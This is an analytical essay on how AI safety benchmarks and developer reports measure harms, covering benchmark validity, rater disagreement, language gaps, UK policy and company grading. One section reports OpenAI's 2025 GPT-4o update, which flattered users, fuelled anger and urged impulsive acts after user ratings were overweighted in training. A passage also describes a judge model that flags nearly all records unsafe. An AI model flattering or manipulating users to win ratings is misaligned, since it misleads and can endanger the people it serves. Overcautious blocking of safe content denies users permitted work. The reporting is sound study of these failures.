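| Test single exchanges in isolation | 143 |
| Tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 |
| Distinguish between levels of severity | 36 |
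| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

Stopping when the patterns repeat is a good way to find common weaknesses, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative.

The first count is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because anyone who wants a repeatable test has to decide in advance what to look for, as IIHS did when it chose which corner of a car to crash. Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 test for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipate. Five test for problems that are well known in other research but that safety testers rarely consider, such as models failing on unfamiliar data. Only two test for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A narrow test becomes misleading when a developer presents it as proof of general safety. A list of what the test excludes would help readers object, but about two-thirds of the benchmarks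 don't provide one.

The lack of severity grades is harder to excuse, because a chatbot that answers one prompt with working instructions for a poison gets a better pass rate than one that answers two with insults. Pass rates can also hide the risk from persistent users. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that success rates for a single attempt can understate the danger from repeated ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

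### Weighting failures by how common they are

Yu and colleagues calculate exposure to self-harm and hate as (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence, which partly corrects for weighting categories equally. They also apply this formula to violence and sexual content for Claude 3 Haiku, but the results they report for these two categories do not follow from it.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed exposure | Recomputed exposure |
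|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

Their appendix gives the two refusal rates the other way round. With those rates, the exposure is 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content, so the main text seems to have swapped the categories for both the refusal rates and the results. With either set of rates, exposure to sexual content is six to ten times as high as exposure to violence, but the printed results suggest the opposite. A developer who relied on the printed results would have worked on the wrong category first. The calculation is public, so anyone can correct it.

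Rare but grave harms rank low even when the calculation is correct. If one query in 100 is a request for an insult and the model refuses 99% of these, the exposure is one in 10,000. If one query in ten million is a request for help with a biological weapon and the model refuses 90% of these, the exposure is one in 100 million. Exposure to insults is therefore 10,000 times higher. Yu and colleagues recognise that frequency is only part of risk and suggest multiplying by severity, but this requires someone to judge how much worse a biological weapon is than an insult.

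Similarly, failures that affect small groups add little to total exposure. Suppose a model mishandles 2% of self-harm queries in English and 50% of those in another language, which accounts for one query in 1,000. If self-harm comes up equally often in both languages, a speaker of the second language is 25 times as likely to get a bad answer, yet the English failures produce 40 times as much total exposure. A tester can avoid hiding this difference by also reporting the failure rate within each group. The prevalence estimates also omit people who don't use the chatbots in the sample.

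Measuring severity in money can add a further bias. Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations would cost a platform with about 1,000 daily users roughly $10,000 a year. They multiply the model's failure rate by the frequency of relevant queries, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and the typical damages. This could help a company plan for legal costs, but if the company ranked all harms this way, harm to people who can't afford to sue would get almost no weight.

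Weighting by use can also change what a comparison between companies means. Yu and colleagues tested how current chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios, and weighted the failures by severity and by each platform's estimated reach. For suicide attempts that cause injury, the potential burden of harm from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. But they estimated that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%, a nearly twentyfold difference, so GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better per conversation. The total could help a health agency decide where to act first, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate per conversation.

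### Construct validity beyond safety

Many of these weaknesses also occur in tests unrelated to safety. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then cut them to 522 by discarding papers that didn't fit the criteria. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They coded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims.

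The reviewers found that 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. About 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the safety benchmarks they read acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

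These percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers' agreement on a random sample of 46 papers averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More importantly for safety, only about 8% of the 445 papers dealt with alignment. If benchmarks for code and reasoning also have vague definitions and no error bars, the same faults in safety benchmarks may come from benchmark builders' general habits rather than from an attempt to make a model look safe.

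Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* survey is broader, covering research on both benchmark validity and safety failures. They found 2,734 records and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant work, included 373 studies from 2018 to 2026. They sorted these into eight subjects, from contaminated test data and AI judges to jailbreaks and governance. For each study they recorded the methods, main finding, limitations and their confidence in it. They did not average the results, because the studies used different attacks, judges and numbers of attempts. The survey is therefore better for finding recurring problems than for estimating how large they are.

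Benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models, like the degree in Strathern's example that no longer distinguishes between students. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to separate the models well. A saturated benchmark can still be accurate, for example if every chatbot passes a test because none of them gives out a certain recipe for poison any more.

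### Weak benchmarks and gamed benchmarks

R-Judge illustrates why a weak benchmark is not proof that anyone gamed it. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Wang and colleagues calculated what a program would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the result is:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

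Answering "unsafe" every time beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.70. A developer could therefore get a respectable score with a program that always answers "unsafe". Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B came close to doing this, recognising only 4% of the safe records. But it may just be a weak and overcautious judge, and nothing in these results suggests that Meta trained it for the test.

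Ulurmak and Kurban also argue that saturation, sensitivity to wording and successful jailbreaks are symptoms that could have several causes. Even when a separate measure of what a benchmark is meant to measure confirms that a score is inflated, a researcher needs evidence of how the inflation happened to say which variant of Goodhart's law is responsible.

The company Scale AI created such a separate measure for maths by writing new school-level questions to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, some leading models did about equally well on both sets, while certain Phi and Mistral models did noticeably worse on the new questions. The gap was associated with signs that models had seen the GSM8K questions in training. This doesn't establish that developers included them deliberately, because public test questions can end up in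 training data by accident.

The reviews also give every benchmark the same weight, whether many companies report it or nobody has used it since publication. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may miss tests that companies develop without formal peer review, and those may matter more to decisions to release a model. Yu and colleagues fear that safety benchmarks will confine debate to technical terms, as they think fairness metrics did. Repeating their count in a few years would show whether benchmarks on predefined risks make up a larger share of all benchmarks than before.

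## Surveys of whose concerns are tested and reported

A benchmark can influence a decision only if somebody runs it and publishes the result. Developers often release a model with a report of its test results, and many customers and officials rely on that report instead of testing the model themselves. Surveys of these reports show which concerns developers mention and omit. Other researchers have studied the languages of the test data and the people who decide whether a reply counts as safe.

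### What developers report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected 186 reports that 54 developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came from developers who tested only their own models, and 20 came from developers who tested both their own and other companies' models.

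The researchers scored the reports on seven kinds of social impact. A report that said nothing about a kind of impact got 0, and a vague remark such as "our model can exhibit bias" got 1. A concrete result with little explanation of the method got 2, and a result with enough detail for readers to understand it in context got 3. For environmental and financial costs, a report could also get 1 for technical details that would help a reader estimate the cost, such as the type of chip. Two people independently scored 390 of the items and gave the same score to 85% of them. The score measures detail, not the quality of the test, so a thorough account of a poor test can get 3.

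| Subject | Release reports that mention it, out of 186 | Outsiders' results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech and violence | 93 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 77 | 154 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 65 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 | 465 |
| Privacy | 32 | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 15 | 0 |

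The last column counts every model separately, so a leaderboard that tests 40 models adds 40 results. The column also depends on the researchers' search terms, which included five broad terms for sensitive content, such as "harm" and "culture", but only "moderation" and "labor" for working conditions. Still, sensitive content also comes first among the release reports, which did not depend on those search terms.

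Only 8.06% of release reports mention the people who label training data and screen out abuse, and outsiders supplied no information about them. Outsiders can measure a chatbot's bias by sending it prompts, but only the developer or its contractors can disclose what a worker in another country earned for reading descriptions of violence.

### What the gap in detail measures

Reuel and colleagues mainly compare the detail of developers' own results, which averaged 0.77, with that of outsiders' results, which averaged 2.64. The 0.77 fits the paper's totals only if it includes results that developers published after release as well as the 186 release reports. At release, academic developers averaged 0.77, the highest of any sector, while companies and non-profits averaged 0.56 and government bodies 0.36, which gives about 0.56 overall. The later results were much more detailed, averaging about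 2.1 by the same arithmetic, but they often came too late to help anyone choose a model. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half after the model.

The comparison also counts omissions only against developers. A release report scored 0 for every subject it omitted, while an outside study was scored only on the subjects it tested. Release reports average about 1.7 on the subjects they mention, so more than half of the gap between their overall average of 0.56 and the outside studies' 2.64 comes from subjects that developers did not mention. The rest comes from less detailed descriptions of the subjects they did mention.

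A statistical model that allowed for the year and for differences between developers and countries still found a large gap between developers' and outsiders' results. In six of the seven subjects, the odds of a higher score were 9 to 105 times lower for developers' results. Reuel and colleagues say the gap holds for all seven, but the estimate for working conditions is close to zero and extremely uncertain because there were no outsiders' results to compare with.

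A developer may have run a test that its report doesn't mention. The survey also can't show whether work on catastrophic risks has displaced work on social impacts, because the researchers excluded tests of dangers such as biological weapons. Detecting such displacement, known as effort substitution, would require figures on staff or spending.

The scoring scheme could also become a target. A company that added one vague sentence on each of the seven subjects would raise its average from 0 to 1, well above the industry average of 0.56, without running any tests. Reuel and colleagues recognise that drawing attention to gaps could encourage this kind of superficial compliance.

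### Changes over time

Reuel and colleagues report that developers now disclose less about environmental impact and bias than they used to. The scores below combine the study's quarterly averages by year.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

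Environmental reporting fell sharply, with most of the drop occurring by early 2023. Some of the drop may reflect a change in who was releasing models. Academic and non-profit developers gave more detail on environmental impact than companies did, so the average would fall if companies released a growing share of the models, even if no developer changed its habits. However, some developers did become less open. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the survey.

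The evidence of a lasting decline is weaker for bias. The average fell to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 but reached 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest level since early 2023. That quarter includes only 11 models, too few to establish a recovery, but the higher average is a reason not to assume that the decline is continuing. Environmental reporting did not recover that quarter, averaging 0.18.

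Environmental cost is therefore a fairly good example of a concern losing ground in company reports, which is one sign of agenda narrowing. An inability to measure it is a poor explanation for the decline, since developers published figures in 2022 and then mostly stopped.

### Which languages the tests cover

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), a review, found that English dominated benchmarks, training methods and research on attacks. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from, rarely appeared. English dominated even though the review excluded studies that dealt only with English. Because of that exclusion, the review can't be used to estimate what share of all safety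 research is in English.

The number of languages in a benchmark can make its coverage look better than it is. Developers often cite tests in a dozen or more languages as evidence that their models are safe for people who speak them. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked what safety datasets contain for Hausa, Swahili and French. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content for either African language. In one dataset, the Hausa translations fell below the quality threshold its creators had set, while Swahili translations from the same process passed comfortably.

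Onuoha and colleagues chose Hausa as a language with few resources and Swahili as one with a moderate amount. If a shortage of text were the whole explanation, Swahili should have had at least some material on self-harm. Researchers may also hesitate to ask native speakers to write distressing prompts. *AfriGuard* used language models to write its prompts because of that concern. That reason is humane, but speakers of Hausa and Swahili still have no native-language test of how a chatbot responds to someone who may be suicidal.

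Translating an English test also carries over its assumptions about what is harmful. *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026) gives the example of MultiJail, which native speakers translated accurately into Thai and eight other languages but which does not account for cultural sensitivities. The same paper describes a dataset of moral choices in 107 languages, and says that such multilingual datasets often lack culture-specific examples. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which covers 11 categories of harm, is the first dedicated safety benchmark for Albanian as far as its creators know. Earlier multilingual tests either omitted Albanian or used machine translations of English prompts.

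The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) looks for the best languages to add to safety testing next by examining how much of each language is in common training data and how well current models handle it. This is practical, because a test is of little use if the automatic judge can't process the replies. But if funders ranked languages by readiness alone, the people whom models serve worst would wait longest for a safety test.

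Outside scrutiny is also uneven by region. Reuel and colleagues found that outsiders mostly tested American models, followed by Chinese ones. Their survey includes one developer from South and Central Asia and none from Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers attribute this partly to their own preference for well-known models. Because the counts are based on where developers are located, they don't show whether even a heavily tested American chatbot was tested in the languages its users speak.

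### Who decides that a reply is unsafe

Scoring a chatbot or training an automatic judge usually requires people to first label some replies as safe or unsafe. A common method is to ask several raters and keep only the majority's answer, which discards any pattern in who disagreed.

The *DICES Dataset* (2023) was an early large attempt to preserve that pattern. It contains 1,340 conversations between people and chatbots, with more than 2.5 million ratings and the age, gender and ethnicity of the raters. In one part, 123 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations, so researchers could compare groups that had seen the same material.

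*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes one conversation that divided raters. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. 36% of the 25 white raters called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

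The majority label in that pool was "unsafe", but it could easily have been different. Suppose a tester recruits 100 raters with these same opinions and labels a conversation unsafe only if more than half of them call it unsafe.

| Raters | "Unsafe" votes from white raters | "Unsafe" votes from Black raters | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 white, 20 Black | 29 | 14 | 43 | Safe |
| 50 white, 50 Black | 18 | 35 | 53 | Unsafe |

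The raters' opinions are the same in both rows. In the first, 14 of the 20 Black raters object, but the label doesn't record this. A chatbot that gave only such replies would get a perfect safety score, and an automatic judge trained on the label would rate them harmless. Recruiting 1,000 raters in the same proportions would make the label look more reliable without changing it.

One conversation chosen as an illustration does not show how often this happens. Even for this conversation, the samples are so small that the true gap between white and Black raters could be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Estimates become less certain as researchers divide raters into smaller groups. The 123 raters in that part of DICES were spread over 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, with about ten people in each, so one person's vote can change a group's result by about ten points.

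*GRASP* (2023) presents a framework for testing whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with everyone else, which helps to distinguish a shared point of view from ordinary disagreement between individuals. It applies the framework to 350 conversations from *DICES Dataset* and to a second dataset with raters from several regions. *DICES Dataset* acknowledges that more work is needed to separate sincere differences from careless rating and badly designed questions. It also leaves open how a developer should act on the differences.

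One option is to call a reply unsafe whenever most members of any group object. In the example above, this would respect the Black raters' judgement. But if 30% of people in every group considered a particular reply unsafe, there would be a 44% chance that at least one of 12 groups of ten raters had a majority against it, even though the groups didn't differ. The rule would label many harmless replies unsafe, and a developer who trained a model on those labels could suppress harmless text about the groups it hoped to protect, as happened in the detoxification experiments. Publishing each group's ratings beside the overall label avoids this problem, though someone still has to decide what to do when groups disagree.

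### Why developers leave concerns out

In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed five company employees, two people from non-profits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. The interviewees gave several reasons why sensitive content gets so much attention. One company employee said that people know more about it than about the other subjects, and that it is easier to define and measure once the cultural background is fixed. A university researcher said that companies worry about reputation, and that toxicity fits how they manage corporate risk better than bias or unequal performance does. Another company employee said that social impact evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, directly affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

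These accounts are informative but not conclusive. The researchers interviewed only ten people, found through their own contacts and further introductions, who can't represent the industry. The interview guide also included instructions to show participants charts of the reporting trends before asking them to explain the trends, which encourages plausible explanations after the fact. The explanations are more useful when checked against what developers report.

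Only 32 release reports mention privacy, which could be partly because testers have trouble finding out what personal information a large model has memorised. Difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the fall in environmental reporting, since developers reported more in 2022. Developers do face obstacles, such as data centre operators that won't reveal where their machines are, but these would have to have become much worse to account for the fall.

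Reuel and colleagues also attribute the lack of reporting on moderators' working conditions to a lack of reliable methods. This is less convincing, because a company can ask its contractors how many people they employ, in which countries and at what pay. The paper's appendix names three sets of standards for such work, from the International Labour Organization, the Partnership on AI and the Fairwork project. Psychological harm to moderators would be harder to measure, but a developer could report pay without measuring it.

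Embarrassment fits the environmental figures better. One company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that firms leave it out to avoid looking bad. But a chatbot that produces racist abuse is also embarrassing, and developers report on sensitive content more than anything else. The difference may be that any user can post a screenshot of an abusive reply, so a company benefits from showing that it has worked on the problem, whereas users can't see how much electricity the company uses. If so, developers are most open about embarrassing problems that outsiders could expose anyway, which would also explain their silence about moderators. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is consistent with both the interviews and the counts.

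Politics may also matter. One company employee said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Bias reporting rose in the quarter when the interviews began, which suggests that not every company was downplaying it. The explanations call for different remedies. A better metric helps where measurement is the obstacle, but it doesn't give companies a reason to publish figures they would rather hide.

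### From safety to security in Britain

A change at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2023 to test advanced AI models, is clearer evidence of a political choice. AI Safety Institute (2024), an account of the institute's early work, lists effects on society among its main areas and describes tests for bias that the institute ran itself.

In one test, the institute asked a chatbot for career advice for a teenager who liked French and history. When the teenager's parents were affluent, the chatbot recommended diplomat 93% of the time and historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The institute also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models and found that stereotypes persisted even though the pictures had improved.

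In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. It also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

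The career advice test shows that the institute had done some of the work it would no longer focus on, but not that bias had ever been a high priority. In the 2024 account, the institute already planned to give particular attention to psychological effects and effects on people's beliefs, so it may have been moving away from bias before the minister's announcement. None of these documents gives the number of staff or tests involved, so the size of the change is unknown.

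The reason was a minister's decision that such questions were outside the institute's job, not the lack of a metric. The institute had designed the test itself, and a drop from 93% to 13% is as easy to understand as any refusal rate.

That decision is defensible if another body works on bias instead. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme and through its work on AI assurance. But in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with these harms. The government was still doing some work on the subject in March 2026, when it updated *AI Insights*, its guidance on bias in language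 models.

Guidance and testing do different things, however. In February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, agreed before Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that organisations using AI remain accountable under existing law for discriminatory outputs (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He also said that regulators mostly check compliance after release, while the institute works closely with large developers and assesses their models beforehand. Moving work on bias out of the institute therefore took it away from the public body with early access to the models. It left more of that work to regulators who act later and to individuals who must first realise that a system has treated them unfairly.

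### Tests built with the people affected

People whom the standard tests overlook can also help design new ones. For the 2023 study *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."*, Gadiraju and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot and discussed its replies. Participants seldom found the replies blatantly offensive or toxic, but they objected to stereotypes they knew from their own lives, such as disabled people inspiring others or needing rescue by the able-bodied. A classifier that detects rude or disrespectful language could give such replies an excellent score.

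The participants recommended training chatbots on material that presents disability positively and reflects a range of identities. The study is evidence that they noticed a problem toxicity scores miss. It reports their views and no product change, so it is not evidence that anyone fixed the problem.

*WinoQueer* (Felkner and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people. The researchers asked about harmful stereotypes and used the answers to write test sentences. Several popular language models showed considerable bias. Further training on text by or about the community reduced this bias somewhat, and social media posts by members worked better than news articles by outsiders. Because the researchers did this training themselves, the result shows only that developers could act on such a test.

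Anthropic is one developer that did act on public views, though it used them to set training rules instead of to design a test. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to survey about 1,000 Americans on which principles a chatbot should follow. It then trained an experimental model on the principles with broad support. That model showed less bias than a comparison model on all nine social categories in BBQ, and did about as well on language and maths. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added a principle from this survey, on respect for disability rights, to the rules it used to train Claude, its commercial chatbot.

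The participants, however, were a sample of the American public and not mainly people with disabilities, and Anthropic decided which of the participants' principles to adopt. A lower bias score on BBQ can't show whether Claude had stopped treating disabled people as inspirational or helpless, because BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions and those complaints were about tone in conversation. A developer could find out by inviting people like Gadiraju and colleagues' participants to question the chatbot before and after the change.

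## Why researchers, firms, advocates and reporters prefer numbers

A benchmark score can persuade strangers, while a complaint about a chatbot's tone persuades only those who trust the people making it. The historian Theodore Porter thinks this is largely why numbers spread. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), he argues that members of a close-knit group can rely on one another's judgement, but that experts fall back on impersonal rules, especially calculation, when rivals or the public distrust that judgement. He calls calculation "a technology of distance".

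Porter's examples are experts who had little choice. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures could mislead investors unless a professional interpreted them. Government regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and largely succeeded in imposing them. A company's accounts could then be legal but still misleading, because accountants had given up much of their freedom to say what the figures concealed.

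The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways, came under similar pressure. From 1936 it could build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked public competition, challenged the Corps' calculations before Congress and forced it to explain them. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency measured the benefits of a dam by different methods and got contradictory results. They fought over the project for more than a decade, and officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent such fights.

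AI developers are in much the same position as the Corps, because outsiders have reason to distrust the judgement of the developers' employees. But Porter also describes how people undermine rules when they have an interest in doing so. Tax accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write more regulations to close them, and the accountants look for loopholes in the new regulations.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens use the word *commensuration* for comparing unlike things on a common scale, and they analyse it as a form of power. Whoever sets the scale decides how much of one thing makes up for another. Suppose a school averages four safety scores to choose a chatbot. One chatbot scores 100 on privacy, bias and weapons but 60 on self-harm, for an average of 90. Another scores 85 on all four. The school chooses the first, although it does much worse on self-harm. A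 parent might object that no amount of privacy makes up for that, but averaging the scores lets a high privacy score offset a low one on self-harm.

Both accounts explain why numbers are useful in general, but not why a particular researcher or company chose one. Some people have stated their reasons, while critics have inferred other motives from careers and commercial incentives. Stated reasons are usually better evidence than inferred motives, although people may prefer to give reasons that flatter them.

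### Researchers and the leaderboard

Machine learning researchers adopted benchmarks partly because a funder wanted them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which had the authority and money to make the Common Task Framework the norm in AI research. Benchmarks in this framework come with training data and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, for example, programs identify handwritten digits and the leaderboard ranks them by accuracy. An official can read such a ranking without understanding how the programs work, which fits Porter's account.

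In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Max Welling says solid benchmarking will keep the field honest. Another researcher, Andrew Gordon Wilson, recalls that deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, once carried a stigma. Striking results on ImageNet, a test of image recognition that researchers broadly understood, began to change researchers' minds, which he thinks might otherwise have taken many more years. In this case, benchmark results helped an unpopular idea overcome the judgement of established experts. Still, Welling wants to move beyond simplistic metrics, and Wilson wants fresh tests.

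Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks made it harder for other ideas to get the same chance as deep learning. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports their observation that several approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded rapidly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning, because its developers could reliably raise their scores by building larger models. They also suggest that if researchers can publish in prestigious places only by achieving record accuracy, the "safest research choice" for their careers is to make small improvements to a proven method.

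Koch also lists problems that an accuracy leaderboard does not measure, including privacy and copyright violations, emotional harm to underpaid data workers, and high energy use. Developers report little on some of these subjects, such as the working conditions of data labellers.

The decline of the older methods is only weak evidence that benchmarks narrowed the agenda. Deep learning may have displaced them because it was better at tasks that people wanted done, in which case its higher scores reflected a real advantage. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had abandoned the older methods even for problems where those methods still worked best. The career motive is also an inference, but a plausible one, because researchers could pursue high scores for their careers without believing that the benchmarks are good. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value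 ideas above leaderboard gains, cites research showing that a method's lead often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method. A researcher's career success could therefore depend partly on which test sets were used.

People who have to use safety metrics at work are more selective. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners who measured representational harms, which occur when a system stereotypes, demeans or ignores a social group. Half the practitioners worked for large technology companies. Researchers had published many tools, datasets and benchmarks for these harms, but the practitioners had various reasons for not relying on them.

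| What practitioners reported | Number, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The published measure might not capture what it claims to | 11 |
| It was not specific enough to their product and its users | 11 |
| These harms took more, or different, information to measure than other harms | 9 |
| A model might have trained on the public test questions | 6 |
| They needed specific assurances about quality | 4 |
| Data licences or security were an obstacle | 3 |
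| They lacked the time to look for existing measures | 2 |
| There was less commercial reason to measure these harms | 2 |
| Competition encouraged them to build a measure of their own | 1 |

Most of these complaints concern the quality of the numbers. A practitioner who tests a customer service chatbot gains little from a general dataset that labels text as "hate speech" without recording which group the text attacks. Some interviewees found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for a private one, which outsiders can't check.

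Interviewees also described obstacles unrelated to quality. Some said their colleagues thought their models were too unlikely to produce openly demeaning text for measuring it to be worthwhile. Others found that colleagues saw no value in measuring a harm that nobody knew how to fix. This attitude can prolong the neglect of a harm, because measuring it may persuade a company to look for a fix, as happened with facial-analysis software.

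The interviewers had a list of seven possible problems, including validity and specificity, and planned to ask about any that a participant had not raised. This may have inflated the two counts of 11, though it doesn't explain why those two problems stood out from the other five. All 12 participants worked on measuring representational harms, so the study doesn't cover companies where nobody does. Many others declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements.

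### OpenAI's user ratings and its testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against its own testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April and gave a detailed explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

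OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how a model behaves. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply has the higher total, 15 to 13.

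| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| One third | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

A modest change in the weights can reverse which reply the training favours. When user ratings count for 10%, they might help identify replies that annoy people for good reason, but at 40% they train the model to flatter.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

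None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not predict well what might happen when a well-meaning user asked for advice and the chatbot agreed with everything.

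OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back an update with positive results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By its own account, then, the company trusted users' response more than its testers' impressions. A commercial motive is also plausible, since people may use a chatbot more if they like it, and a company employee told Reuel and colleagues that social impact testing often depends on whether it helps sales. OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle this, and a company may find it easier to admit to misreading the evidence than to putting growth first.

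One bad launch can't show that testers' impressions are generally more reliable than user ratings. Outsiders don't know how often testers doubted updates that turned out to be harmless. Their doubts about this update were also vague, so overruling them probably looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. The larger mistake was to treat the ratings as an answer to the testers' concern. Flattery tends to win good ratings, so adding users to the same A/B test would only have made the favourable result look more certain.

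OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The new tests should make sycophancy harder to overlook, but they won't catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure. Acting on qualitative evidence might catch such a problem, if OpenAI keeps its promise. A public record of launches that testers had delayed or stopped would help outsiders judge whether it does.

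### Grading companies to put pressure on them

Advocates may want a score to become a target. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, says competition may reward companies for putting profits ahead of safety. It publishes grades to make these companies' safety practices visible and comparable, and so put pressure on their reputations.

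The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth edition, came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

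| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
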